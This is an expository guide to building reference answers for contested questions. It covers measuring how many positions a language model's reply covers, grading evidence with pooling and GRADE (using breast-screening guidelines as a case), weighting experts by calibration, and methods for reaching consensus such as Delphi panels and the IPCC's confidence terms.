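Poole-Dayan and colleagues also compared coverage with slant, the degree to which readers judge that an answer favours one side. They took the slant scores from an earlier study in which people compared pairs of replies. Models that covered more positions tended to seem less neutral (the correlation between coverage and neutrality was −0.41). For example, o4-mini had the highest coverage on the political questions, and the earlier study ranked it the second most slanted model.

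This fits the conflict between coverage and equal approval that Stray and colleagues describe, but the evidence is weak. The comparison covers only seven models and 15 questions. With seven data points, a correlation has to be stronger than about ±0.75 to pass the usual 5% significance test, so chance could easily produce −0.41. The comparison is also between models rather than versions of the same reply, so it doesn't show that adding a position makes a reply seem more slanted. If the correlation is real, one plausible explanation is that a bland reply can seem neutral while leaving out most positions.

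### Positions from online discussions

Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) describe PluralEval, a method that builds a list of positions from comments people have already posted, in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*. The method splits each comment into atomic claims, which express one opinion each, then groups the claims that make the same point and summarises each group. A language model then judges whether a reply expresses each summary. They applied the method to about 1,200 Reddit threads on economics, politics and personal disputes.

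A builder who used this method for the streets question would start with comments like "The closures are great for the kids, but my mother can't get to the chemist any more." This comment contains two claims that belong in different groups. Sorting whole comments would put it in only one group and lose one of the claims.

PluralEval is cheaper than OvertonBench because it needs no new participants, but it measures whether a reply expresses an opinion, not whether the people who hold that opinion would feel represented. The judging model is also lenient. In a check on 100 pairs of replies and opinions, where guessing would have been right half the time, it agreed with human raters on 80%. Most of its errors were matches between opinions that were related but different. For instance, it might count a reply as covering the complaints about disabled access because the reply says that some residents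 find the closures inconvenient.

Mundada and colleagues argue that this leniency doesn't affect comparisons between models because it applies to all of them. That is reasonable for ranking models, but a checker who wants to know whether a particular reply left out disabled residents needs the judgement of that reply to be right.

Reddit users aren't representative of any city or country either. After a peer reviewer raised this, Mundada and colleagues agreed to present their results as specific to Reddit. A builder can still use a forum to find positions, as long as they don't treat the number of comments supporting a position as a measure of how many residents hold it.

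They found that the models covered fewer of the opposing opinions when a user revealed their own belief. A builder who uses a model to list positions should therefore ask for them without saying which one they favour.

### Merging and splitting positions

Another peer reviewer of PluralEval worried that some groups might duplicate others. For example, there might be one group for the view that an action is morally right and another for the view that it is socially acceptable. Mundada and colleagues replied that human raters preferred their groups to those of a leading alternative method 65.5% of the time. This suggests that their method is better than the alternative, but not that every group is distinct.

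The same reply can score differently depending on how the positions are divided. Suppose a reply to the streets question covers every version of expansion but omits the case for keeping current access. In the record, 80% of residents favour some kind of expansion.

| How the builder divides the positions | Positions covered | Coverage, counting positions equally | Coverage, weighted by residents |
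|---|---|---|---|
| The original three | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Both kinds of expansion merged | 1 of 2 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Exemptions for vans and for disabled drivers listed separately | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Current access split by reason: deliveries or disabled access | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

A builder could move the score from 0.50 to 0.75 by choosing how to divide the positions, without any change in the reply or in public opinion. Wu and Bodhwani make the same point about combining the outputs of several models. If every position has equal weight, splitting one into two can increase its influence. Weighting positions by the share of residents who hold them avoids the problem here, because the shares of the two parts add up to the share of the original position. But it creates another problem, since a reply that ignores a fifth of the city still scores 0.80.

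Software that groups texts by similarity has the same problem, because someone has to set how similar two texts must be to count as a match. Yang and colleagues tried three settings on the task about everyday objects. The models' coverage, as a fraction of the coverage a second group of people achieved, was 0.21 with the strictest setting, 0.40 with the middle one and 0.60 with the loosest. A coverage score therefore means little unless the builder also reports how finely the list divides the positions.

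A workable rule is to split a position only if its parts are different answers to the question, and to record different reasons for the same answer as arguments under one position. Exempting only delivery vans and exempting only disabled drivers are different policies, so they should be separate positions if people hold both. Residents who want to keep current access because of deliveries and those who want to keep it because of disabled access want the same policy, so they share one position with two arguments. A reply must still give both arguments to pass the checklist of facts. The builder should also settle the division before seeing any replies, to avoid adjusting it in favour of one of them.

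### Estimating how many are missing

A simple way to decide when to stop searching is to check whether new material still adds anything. Majer and colleagues tested this on book reviews by taking a book's reviews in batches of ten and measuring how closely each sentence in a new batch resembled the most similar sentence in the earlier ones. The similarity levelled off after about 100 reviews, so they used samples of that size in further experiments.

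A builder could read residents' comments in the same way and stop when several batches in a row add no new position, but could still miss rare positions. A random sample of 100 comments has about a 37% chance of missing a position that appears in 1% of all comments, and it takes about 300 comments to reduce that chance to 5%. If disabled residents rarely post on the forum, reading more of it may not reveal their positions.

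Capture-recapture is a way to estimate how many positions are missing. Ecologists use it to count fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later make a second catch. If a fifth of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about a fifth of all the fish.

Two builders can do the same with arguments, which suit the method better than positions because there are more of them. Suppose the builders work separately on the streets question, and one lists 12 arguments and the other 10, with 8 on both lists. Together they have found 12 + 10 − 8 = 14. The first builder found 8 of the second builder's 10 arguments, which suggests that the first list contains about 80% of all the arguments there are. The total would then be 12 / 0.8 = 15. This simple estimate tends to be too high when the numbers are small, so statisticians often use Chapman's version:

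(12 + 1) × (10 + 1) / (8 + 1) − 1 = 143 / 9 − 1 ≈ 14.9

The builders have 14 arguments, so they can estimate that about one is missing. They could agree in advance to stop once the estimated number missing falls below one, which it just does here. However, the standard error of the estimate is about 1.2, so it would not be surprising if two or three arguments were missing.

The calculation assumes that the builders search independently and that every argument is equally easy to find. If the builders think alike, this doesn't hold and the estimate is too low. Suppose there are 25 arguments and both builders are young, able-bodied cyclists, who might think of 15 of them but would never think of the other ten, which come from couriers, carers and disabled residents. If one builder finds 12 of the 15 and the other finds 10, the expected overlap is 12 × 10 / 15 = 8. These are the same numbers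 as in the earlier example, so the estimate is again 14.9. That is close to the 15 arguments such cyclists might think of, but it leaves out the other ten.

The builders should therefore come from different sides of the dispute. Two language models are probably a poor choice, because they may have similar gaps. When Yang and colleagues pooled the output of several models, each additional model added few human answers that the earlier ones had missed, and the whole pool still covered fewer than a single sample of people did. Two models could list nearly the same arguments, which would make an incomplete list look complete in the estimate.

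The estimate can also be too high if the builders divide up the sources. If one reads only traders' letters and the other only letters from disability groups, their lists will overlap less than they would by chance. The estimate can also be too high if the builders fail to recognise the same argument in different words. In the example, missing two of the eight matches would make the lists appear to contain 16 different arguments and give an estimate of 19.4. The builders should agree on how finely to divide the arguments before they count the overlap.

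Researchers have used this calculation to estimate how many studies their searches missed in systematic reviews, which try to find every study on a question. It is easier to apply there because two searchers can readily tell whether they have found the same study. The method doesn't seem to have an established use for lists of arguments, so a high estimate is a reason to keep searching, but a low one is only weak evidence that the list is complete.

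### Detecting positions that a reply leaves out

Once the list exists, a checker has to find which entries a reply omits. Chang, Tomanek and colleagues (2024) did early work on this in *Detecting Hallucination and Coverage Errors in Retrieval Augmented Generation for Controversial Topics*. They took arguments on 72 topics from ProCon, a website whose editors compile points for and against. They gave a language model one to three arguments per side and asked it to write a reply using all of them and no others. They counted it as a coverage error if the reply dropped an argument completely.

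Chang and colleagues then compared three ways of detecting these errors. The first counts how many words from the given arguments also appear in the reply. The second, called salience, uses the model's internal calculations to estimate how much each word of an argument contributed to the reply. The third is a separate language model trained to recognise omissions. To train it, they took replies that covered every argument and added an unused argument to the list, so that each reply had a known omission.

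Each method's score is the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen faulty reply a higher error score than a randomly chosen sound one. Guessing scores 0.5. On real omissions of whole arguments, word matching scored 0.795, salience 0.852 and the trained model 0.905. But on a mixed set of less clear errors, including replies that dropped only part of an argument, the trained model fell to 0.756 and word matching did best, at 0.834. Partial omissions matter for a contested question. For example, a reply might say that the closures affect disabled residents but leave out that some can no longer reach a clinic.

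These models are old, and newer ones may well do better. The more lasting limitation is that Chang and colleagues took ProCon's list as given, so their detectors can show that a reply left out an argument on the list, but not that the list itself lacks one. They acknowledge that such a list is hard to create, that people will dispute its contents, and that sorting everything into pro and con can leave out important distinctions. On the streets question, a detector working from a pro-and-con list could give full marks to a reply that never mentions exemptions, the option 30% of residents prefer.

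## Weighing the evidence behind each position

Studies can settle only the factual part of a position, so the builder weighs the evidence for each factual claim the position depends on. This means estimating the effect, with its margin of error, and rating how far to trust that estimate.

### Why counting studies fails

The obvious shortcut is to count how many studies found an effect. Suppose that closing streets to cars really does reduce injuries by 10%, and that ten cities have each measured this with a standard error of 7 percentage points. (The standard error is the typical distance between a study's result and the truth when only chance is at work.) By the usual convention, a result is statistically significant if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, so a city has to find a drop of 13.7% or more. The probability that a study detects a real effect in this way is its power.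 If Z is a random number from the standard bell curve,

Power of one study = P(Z > 1.96 − 10/7) = P(Z > 0.53) ≈ 0.30

On average, three of the ten studies will find a statistically significant effect and seven won't. Someone who writes the reference answer by counting studies will report that most found no effect.

Pooling averages the studies' results, so chance errors partly cancel out. If ten studies each have a standard error of 7 points, their average has a standard error of 7/√10, or about 2.21 points.

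Power of the pooled studies = P(Z > 1.96 − 10/2.21) = P(Z > −2.56) ≈ 0.995

Pooling the same ten studies that seemed to count against the closures is almost certain to detect the effect. Counting significant results becomes less reliable with more studies, because the chance that more than half are significant falls from just under 5% with ten studies to under 2% with twenty.

*Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* describes the traditional version of vote counting, in which each study scores +1, 0 or −1 and the most common score wins. A milder version is similarly misleading. *Exploring Language Learning as a Potential Tool against Cognitive Impairment* points out that reviewers who find that five of ten studies support a hypothesis may call the evidence "variable", when the studies may just have been small. Power of 30% is a plausible assumption.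 *Negativland*, an article on unpublished findings in psychology, cites a survey of 6,155 statistical tests in journals from 1982 that found average power of 17% for small effects and 57% for medium ones.

McKenzie and Brennan (2019) call counting by statistical significance "unacceptable" in *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, a chapter in the handbook of Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews of health research. Cochrane does allow reviewers to count the direction of each result. A systematic review to determine the effect of strategies to sustain chronic disease prevention programmes did this because it had too few studies to pool. In the streets example, each study has a 92% chance of showing some drop in injuries, so about nine of the ten would show one. A standard test on the directions alone would detect the effect about 82% of the time.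 Counting directions is a decent fallback when reports leave out the numbers needed for pooling, but it treats a 1% drop and a 30% drop as the same.

Studies differ in precision, so a pooled average usually weights each study by one divided by the square of its standard error. A city that measured injuries with a standard error of 3.5 points would count four times as much as one with a standard error of 7.

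Pooling can still give a badly wrong estimate if some results are missing. In the example, a study had to find a drop of at least 13.7% to be significant, so every significant study overstates the true 10%. If journals published only those studies, the pooled estimate would be about 18%, nearly twice the true drop. Critics have raised the same concern about minimum wage studies. Jaksic, Perneger and Combescure (2026), in *Statistically significant results from low-power analyses*, used simulations to measure this bias. For a medium-sized effect and power of at least 80%, significant results overstated the effect by less than 13% on average, and the bias grew as power fell.

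Pooling also does not remove an error that the studies share. For example, cities may tend to close streets after a year with unusually many injuries, and injuries would probably have fallen the next year anyway. All ten studies would then exaggerate the benefit, and so would their average, despite its narrow margin of error. The builder therefore needs to judge separately how far to trust the pooled estimate.

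### Grading the evidence step by step

The most widely used system for that judgement in medicine is GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). Reviewers use it to grade the evidence for one outcome at a time. Studies of car-free streets, for example, would get one grade for injuries, another for delivery times and a third for disabled residents' trips.

Reviewers first rate evidence by its study design. Evidence from randomised trials starts at "high", because chance decides who gets the treatment and the groups should otherwise be alike. Evidence from observational studies, in which researchers compare groups that formed in some other way, normally starts at "low".

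They then look for five kinds of problem, and rate the evidence down by one or two levels for each serious one.

| Reason for rating down | What it means | How it might arise with the streets |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Flaws in the studies could push the result one way | Cities closed streets after an unusually bad year |
| Inconsistency | Results differ by more than chance can explain | Injuries halved in one city and rose in another |
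| Indirectness | The studies cover other people, places or outcomes than the question does | All the studies come from flat cities with good trams |
| Imprecision | The margin of error allows quite different conclusions | The drop could be anything from 0% to 30% |
| Publication bias | Studies with unwelcome results probably stayed unpublished | Only cities that liked their results reported them |

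Reviewers can also rate observational evidence up if the effect is large (the usual guide is a doubling or halving of risk), if a bigger dose has a bigger effect, or if the likely biases would have hidden the effect rather than created it.

The result is one of four grades. "High" means that the reviewers are confident that the true effect is close to the estimate. With "moderate", it is probably close but could be substantially different. With "low", confidence is limited, and with "very low" the true effect probably differs substantially from the estimate. (The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has its own confidence terms, which also take into account how far experts agree.)

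If the only evidence that closures reduce injuries is before-and-after counts, that evidence starts at low, and the problem of unusually bad years could bring it down to very low. A year of measurements on closed streets and similar open ones might show that late deliveries became three times as common. This evidence would also start at low, but reviewers who found no serious flaws could raise it to moderate because the effect is so large. The claim behind "keep current access" would then have a better grade than the claim behind "expand broadly".

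The official procedure doesn't average such grades into a single score for each position, and *Guidance to best tools and practices for systematic reviews* explains why. Reviewers grade each outcome, and a guideline panel then uses a different process to weigh the outcomes against each other and make a recommendation. A builder who averaged the grades would be doing the panel's job without noticing, because any average depends on an assumption about how much an injury matters compared with a late parcel.

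### How far raters agree, and what critics say

Two careful people can give the same studies different grades. Researchers usually measure their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement between reviewers, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In *Efficacy of different intensities of percutaneous electrolysis for musculoskeletal pain*, two reviewers agreed on 94% of their ratings of the evidence, with a kappa of 0.85. Those figures imply that the reviewers would have agreed on about 60% by chance alone, so the raw percentage makes their agreement look better than it should. In another review, *Concerns of Using Large Language Models in Health Care Research and Practice*, one reviewer graded evidence alongside three colleagues in turn, with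 kappas of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0.

These figures come from colleagues who agreed on the rules beforehand. The electrolysis team had even fixed how many serious problems led to each grade, which makes agreement easier but doesn't show that another team would pick the same rules. *Evidence Mapping, Certainty Appraisal, and Acupoint Prescription Pattern Mining of Acupuncture* graded everything again instead of reusing the grades in earlier reviews, because those reviews might have differed in strictness. A builder who copies grades from several reviews into one record may likewise be mixing strict grades with lenient ones.

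A builder can test their own grades by copying the design of a 2012 study by Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues. *From the Trenches* took three systematic reviews, chose the important outcomes in advance and had two reviewers grade the evidence independently. For a contested question, it would make sense to choose reviewers from opposite sides.

Critics of GRADE object that its starting levels favour questions that suit randomised trials. Researchers are unlikely to randomise a hundred city centres, so evidence about streets will rarely be rated above low, however good it is. Defenders reply that the difficulty of running a trial doesn't make the alternative more reliable, and that reviewers can rate strong observational evidence up. Newer guidance also lets observational studies start at high if reviewers assess their biases with a suitably strict tool. The defenders seem right about reliability,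 but readers easily take "low certainty" to mean "probably doesn't work", when it means that the effect could be larger or smaller than the estimate.

Another complaint is that the grades hide a lot of judgement behind a formal procedure. Defenders accept that grading involves judgement, but say the benefit of GRADE is that reviewers have to write down their reasons, so a critic can find the step they dispute. This is a good reply as long as the builder copies the reasons into the record along with the grade.

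The grade can also depend on how large an effect must be to matter, which is a value judgement. *Breast Cancer (Update)* (2024), a draft screening guideline from the Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care, provides an example. Six trials of women in their fifties gave an estimate of 0.50 fewer breast cancer deaths per 1,000 women over ten years, with a margin of error from 0.23 to 0.73. When the task force counted only a reduction of at least 1 death per 1,000 as important, it graded the evidence low and concluded that screening may make little or no difference. With a threshold of 0.5, it concluded that screening may reduce deaths but graded the evidence very low. The margin of error from these same trials lies entirely below 1 but includes 0.5.

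### Breast screening for women in their forties

Official bodies have looked at much the same evidence on mammograms for women in their forties and reached different recommendations. For women at average risk, the main ones are:

- Every two years from age 40, according to the US Preventive Services Task Force's *Screening for Breast Cancer* (2024).
- Every year from 40, according to the American College of Radiology and the Society of Breast Imaging.
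- Every year from 45, with the option of starting at 40, according to the American Cancer Society, as the Los Angeles Times' *When should you get a mammogram?* (2026) reports.
- An offer of screening from 40, and a start by 50 at the latest, according to the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists.
- A discussion with a doctor in the forties and routine screening from 50, according to the American College of Physicians in *Screening for Breast Cancer in Asymptomatic, Average-Risk Adult Females* (2026). Women in their forties who then choose screening get it every two years.
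- No systematic screening in the forties, according to the Canadian draft, although women who want a mammogram after hearing about the benefits and harms should get one every two to three years.

The two task forces explain their reasoning in the most detail, so they are the easiest to compare. In the table, "overdiagnosis" means finding a cancer that would never have caused the woman trouble.

| | US task force | Canadian task force |
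|---|---|---|
| Fall in breast cancer deaths in trials of women in their forties | 12% (margin of error 0% to 27%) | 15% (7% to 22%) |
| Extra deaths prevented per 1,000 women by starting at 40 instead of 50, in models | 1.3 | 0.52 |
| Extra overdiagnosed cancers per 1,000 women | 2, in models | 1.95, in trials |
| False alarms per 1,000 women | About 500 more over a lifetime, in models | 368 over ten years, in screening records |
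| Judgement of the benefit | Moderate | Small |
| Judgement of the harms | Small | Small, but above the threshold for extra tests |
| Certainty | Moderate | Very low |

The Canadian and American task forces mostly agree about the trials. No new trial includes an unscreened group, so both rely largely on the same old ones from Sweden, Britain, Canada and New York. The Canadian estimate from these trials is slightly more favourable to screening than the American one. When the Canadian task force excluded the Canadian National Breast Screening Study and other trials with a high risk of bias, the estimated fall in deaths changed from 15% to 13%, and the margin of error just included no effect. Someone judging the evidence by counting significant results would have changed their verdict, although the estimate had hardly moved.

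The US and Canadian task forces also agree closely on overdiagnosis. Their evidence differs mainly on how many deaths screening prevents in absolute terms. The US task force commissioned six computer models and gave weight to a rise in breast cancer among American women in their forties, which averaged 2% a year from 2015 to 2019. In Canada the rise was 0.77% a year, and the task force there argued that more diagnoses don't automatically justify more screening. Its own model estimated a smaller benefit, and it considered that evidence very uncertain. Some of the difference may be real, since the two populations differ, and breast cancer death rates are about 40% higher among Black American women than among white American women.

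Study design matters even more than the choice of model. In the Canadian review, the estimated benefit over ten years was 0.27 fewer deaths per 1,000 women in trials and 0.94 in cohort studies, which follow women who did and didn't attend screening. Trials tend to understate the benefit for women who attend, because they include everyone invited. Observational studies tend to overstate it, partly because women who attend may be healthier to begin with. The number of harms per death prevented therefore depends heavily on which figure the builder uses.

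| For each breast cancer death prevented | Using the trials | Using the cohort studies |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | About 3,700 | About 1,060 |
| Overdiagnosed cancers | 7.2 | 2.1 |
| Women with extra tests but no cancer | About 1,360 | About 390 |
| Women with a biopsy but no cancer | About 200 | About 58 |

The Canadian task force also reviewed 82 studies of what women value. Most women aged 40 and over would probably accept up to six overdiagnosed cancers to prevent one death. The cohort estimate of overdiagnosis is well within that limit, and the trial estimate is slightly above it. But a majority might accept only 10 to 15 needless biopsies per death prevented, and the cohort and trial estimates are both far higher. Similarly, overdiagnosis stayed below the task force's threshold for important harm (5 per 1,000 women), while extra tests (368 against a threshold of 150) and biopsies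 (55 against 15) exceeded theirs. A reference that presented the dispute as deaths averted against overdiagnosis would therefore omit the extra tests and biopsies, the harms that most influenced the task force's judgment.

One way to separate evidence from values is to ask what each body would recommend if it used the other's numbers. The US task force's history suggests that different numbers could change its advice. In 2016 it left the decision to individual women in their forties, and it changed that advice in 2024 because of new models and the rise in diagnoses, without any new trial comparing screening with no screening. Canada might change its advice too. Its review found that a majority of women in their forties might think the benefit worth the harms when researchers described it as moderate or large, but might not when they described it as small.

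But the numbers don't fully explain the disagreement. According to NEJM Clinician's *New ACP Breast Cancer Screening Recommendations*, the American College of Physicians used the same systematic reviews as the US task force, plus Canadian and European ones, and still kept 50 as the starting age. The College's reason, given in its *New guidance from ACP says all average risk females aged 50-74*, is that the harms may outweigh the "uncertain benefits" at younger ages. It is hard to tell how much of this reflects a stricter standard of proof and how much reflects greater concern about false alarms, because both lead to the same recommendation.

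Radiologists reject the college's guidance. HealthDay's *ACP Updates Breast Cancer Screening Recommendations* (2026) quotes their two societies, which call its information "outdated and hyperbolic" and warn of thousands of additional deaths a year. A reference answer should mention that radiologists earn money from mammograms, but this doesn't show that they are wrong.

For this question, the builder's record should present the trial results and the overdiagnosis estimates as largely agreed, describe the disagreement about how many deaths screening prevents, and treat how many false alarms are acceptable as a value question for women in their forties. It should also give absolute numbers, because "a 15% fall in deaths" and "one death prevented for every 3,700 women screened" leave very different impressions of the same Canadian estimate.

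### Weighting experts by their accuracy

Sometimes there are too few studies to pool, and the builder has to rely on experts' estimates. Roger Cooke, a mathematician, developed a method for combining these estimates that puts Goldman's advice about track records into practice. The experts answer the questions of interest along with some test questions. The organiser knows the answers to the test questions, or soon will, but the experts don't. The organiser then weights each expert's other answers by how well that expert did on the test questions.

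For each quantity, an expert gives the three values that the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These divide the possible answers into four ranges. If the expert judges uncertainty well, 5% of the true answers should fall in the lowest range, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest.

Suppose there are 20 test questions about the effects of earlier street closures. Anna's true answers fall 1, 9, 9 and 1 across the four ranges, exactly as they should. Ben's fall 3, 7, 8 and 2, so he is somewhat overconfident. Carla's fall 5, 5, 5 and 5, which means that half the true answers were outside ranges that she thought would contain 90% of them. Cooke measures the gap between the observed shares s and the expected shares p as

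I = Σ s × ln(s / p)

and multiplies it by twice the number of questions. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance, which comes from a standard statistical table (the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom). Anna scores 1, Ben 0.27 and Carla 0.00014.

An expert could be well calibrated by giving uselessly wide ranges, so each expert also gets an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight is the product of the calibration and information scores, or zero if calibration falls below a cut-off. If Anna's information score is 1 and Ben's is 1.5, their products are 1 and 0.40, so Anna gets 71% of the weight and Ben gets 29%. Carla gets no weight because her calibration score is below the cut-off.

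When researchers set the weights using some of the test questions and checked them on the rest, the method usually beat giving every expert the same weight, though by a smaller margin than when they used the same questions for both. The method depends on finding test questions that resemble the real one. For breast screening, an organiser could ask experts to predict next year's rate of false alarms, but their accuracy may be a poor guide to how well they can predict deaths over 20 years. With only a few test questions, luck can decide the weights. The experts also have to take part, so the builder can't use the method to weight people whose views are known only from publications. Test questions, like any track record, don't help with value questions.

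### Language models as judges of conflicting sources

If a builder gives a language model the sources and asks which side has the better evidence, the model may favor the source most relevant to the question over the one with the strongest support. An early study, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan and colleagues, 2024), gave models web pages that supported opposite answers to a question and measured how often each page's answer won. Editing a page to make it more relevant to the question made it more convincing, while many stylistic changes that influence people, such as adding scientific references, made no difference or even reduced its success. A shop owners' campaign page that repeated the resident's question word for word could therefore beat a careful study with a technical title.

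Those models are long out of date, but *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) found related problems. It sorted conflicts between search results into types that call for different responses. If one source is outdated, the model should give the newer answer, but if researchers disagree, it should report both sides. Models often gave the wrong type of response, and they did better when prompted to reason about the conflict first.

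*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) had several copies of a model each defend the answer in a different document, and another copy combine the results. This worked better than simpler methods but left much room for improvement, especially when more documents supported one answer than another. This weakness matters to anyone building a reference answer because it resembles counting documents as votes, and those documents may all rely on one source.

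Asking a model for balance doesn't ensure that it weighs the evidence. *ConflictScore* (2026), a method for measuring how models handle conflicting evidence, includes a prompt that tells a model to hedge and to consider all perspectives in the documents. This may well make the model mention a disagreement, but it doesn't tell the model to give more weight to a randomised trial than to a blog post. It could also encourage false balance if only one side has good evidence.

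The way researchers score these systems adds some uncertainty. In *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025), language models labelled the documents and judged the answers, and people checked samples of the labels and judgments. If the judging model shares the tested model's bias toward relevant-sounding text, it may give high scores to answers that rely too heavily on that text.

Newer models may do better, and a builder can test the one they plan to use by reordering the sources, adding three copies of one study under different headlines, or rewriting a weak source so that it repeats the question. None of this changes the evidence, so if the model's verdict changes, the builder shouldn't use that verdict as a weight. It is safer to have the model extract each study's design, result, standard error and funder, then check those entries against the originals and pool the results with ordinary arithmetic.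 People with different views can then grade the evidence and write down their reasons.

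## Writing a consensus summary from experts who disagree

Once several experts have judged the evidence separately, the builder has to combine their judgements into a consensus summary, which often says less than any one of them believes. The experts can agree on it without meeting, write it together in person, or negotiate it with the governments that will use it.

### Delphi rounds and consensus panels

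In the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts answer a questionnaire separately and don't learn who gave which answer. An organiser sends everyone the spread of answers and the reasons behind them, and the experts answer again. After two or three rounds, the organiser reports the median answer and how widely the answers vary.

Suppose nine road-safety researchers estimate how much injuries would fall if the city closed more streets. In the first round they say 5, 5, 8, 10, 10, 12, 12, 15 and 30%, so the median is 10%. The researcher who said 30% explains that other cities rebuilt dangerous junctions while the streets were closed. If the others find this persuasive, some will raise their estimates. Otherwise, the researcher may come down to 15%, either persuaded by the others' arguments or tired of disagreeing with eight colleagues. The spread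 narrows in both cases, and would also narrow if the researcher dropped out, so the organiser can't tell from the spread alone what happened. Organisers should therefore ask people why they changed their answers, and keep the last answers of anyone who leaves.

If the experts vote on statements instead of giving numbers, the organiser needs a cut-off for consensus. A statement that nine of twelve experts accept passes at 75% and fails at 80%, so the organiser should fix the cut-off before the first round.

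When experts contribute anonymously, a junior researcher can more easily contradict a famous one, but the experts can't question each other directly. A consensus panel allows direct questioning. The US National Institutes of Health ran such panels for decades. Members who had taken no public side listened to specialists for about two days, drafted a statement and revised it after hearing objections. Such a panel produces a reasoned text quickly.

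Experts who discuss a question together can converge on a view that one of them has voiced and become too sure of it. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) warn climate scientists about this in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*. They suggest that each author write down an assessment before the group discusses it. Collecting individual judgments first is also the best feature of the Delphi method.

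A panel may also hide disagreement to look united. In *When is consensus knowledge based?*, the philosopher Boaz Miller recounts the story of a 1956 report on atomic radiation from the US National Academy of Sciences. The leading geneticists who drafted it hid their strong disagreement about how much radiation was safe. They feared that physicists would claim the subject if geneticists seemed divided, and they thought the public would cope badly with uncertainty. A reference answer based on that report would have presented a contested question as settled.

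### The IPCC's confidence terms and line-by-line approval

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate research for 195 member governments. The IPCC's *Background material* (2026), a workshop paper the Panel has not endorsed, describes how the Panel produces a report. Governments agree on the scope and nominate authors. Outside experts review one draft, and experts and governments review the next. The authors must answer every comment, and the IPCC publishes both. The review round that included governments drew 32,000 comments on one volume of the last assessment.

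Governments then meet to accept the report as a whole and approve its Summary for Policymakers line by line. If the approved summary no longer matches a chapter, the authors may adjust the chapter slightly, a step known as trickle-back. The whole process takes three to four years, and governments will find the summary hard to disown because they approved every line.

The authors, not the governments, judge how certain each finding is. They rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust according to its type, amount, quality and consistency, and they rate agreement as low, medium or high. Mastrandrea and colleagues' rules for what to report next are roughly these:

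| Ratings | What the authors report |
|---|---|
| Robust evidence and high agreement | A confidence level or a probability |
| Robust evidence or high agreement, but not both | A confidence level or a probability if possible, otherwise the two ratings |
| Limited evidence and low agreement | The two ratings only |

The five confidence levels run from "very low" to "very high". No formula turns the ratings into a level, though more evidence and more agreement should generally mean more confidence. For probabilities, "likely" means at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. "About as likely as not" means 33% to 66%, and authors may not use it to say that they don't know. Confidence is separate from probability, so a person can be very confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads.

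A builder who uses this scale should record both ratings, because a single level may not show why there is doubt. "Medium confidence" might mean that ten researchers all rely on one study, or that researchers interpret a dozen good studies differently. More research would help in the first case, but in the second a reader needs to know what the researchers disagree about.

The IPCC still uses this guidance from 2010. *Confident, likely, or both?* reports criticism that authors applied the terms inconsistently in the Fifth Assessment Report and that the differences between the scales remain unclear.

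Approval by consensus is also slow. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary of the 63rd Session of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2025) describes the Panel's deliberations that October as lengthy, difficult and "not always fruitful". The main item was the workplan for the next assessment. Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is unprecedented in IPCC history* quotes one delegation's objection that governments don't normally negotiate the timeline. Because these disputes were about scheduling, they show that needing everyone's consent can delay decisions, but not that governments distort the findings.

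The IPCC's rules allow a formal minority report on the summary, but Hulme writes in *Scientific Consensus-seeking* that governments and authors rarely use this option. He adds that people who know the IPCC well disagree about what its consensus represents. Some see it as the least that nearly everyone can accept, and others as the full range of expert opinion.

### When majority votes contradict each other

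Someone building a reference answer might put each claim to a vote, hoping to avoid negotiation. Suppose three experts consider whether doctors should prescribe a new drug. They all agree that doctors should prescribe it only if it lowers deaths and that gain would outweigh the side effects.

| | It lowers deaths | The gain would outweigh the side effects | Doctors should prescribe it |
|---|---|---|---|
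| Expert A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expert B | Yes | No | No |
| Expert C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Suppose three experts disagree about whether doctors should prescribe a drug. A thinks it lowers deaths and that this benefit outweighs the side effects, so A would prescribe it. B agrees that it lowers deaths but thinks the side effects are too harsh. C thinks a drop in deaths would outweigh the side effects but doubts that the drug causes one. Each expert is consistent, but a summary that followed the majority on every claim would not be. It would say that the drug lowers deaths, that this benefit would outweigh the side effects, and that doctors should not prescribe it. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

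Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem goes beyond majority voting. Suppose a procedure accepts any consistent set of opinions from each expert, counts every expert equally, and decides each claim by the same rule, using only the experts' opinions on that claim. If the claims are linked like the ones above, no such procedure can guarantee a verdict on every claim without contradictions. The builder therefore has to relax at least one of these conditions or accept that the summary may have gaps or contradictions.

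One option is to vote on the premises and derive the conclusion from them. Here the summary would recommend the drug, although two of the three experts oppose it. Another is to vote only on the conclusion. The summary would then advise against the drug but could not give a reason, because a majority rejects each possible one.

The choice also affects how often the experts get the answer right. Suppose for a moment that both premises are factual, and that each expert judges each one correctly 70% of the time, independently. The chance that a majority of three is right about one premise is

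0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

If both premises are true, the experts have a 0.784², or 61%, chance of getting both right by voting on each premise. If they vote on the conclusion instead, each expert accepts it only if they accept both premises, which has a probability of 0.7², or 49%. The chance that at least two of them accept it is also about 49%.

| Chance of the right conclusion | Voting on premises | Voting on the conclusion |
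|---|---|---|
| Both premises true | 61% | 49% |
| One premise true | 83% | 89% |
| Both premises false | 95% | 98% |

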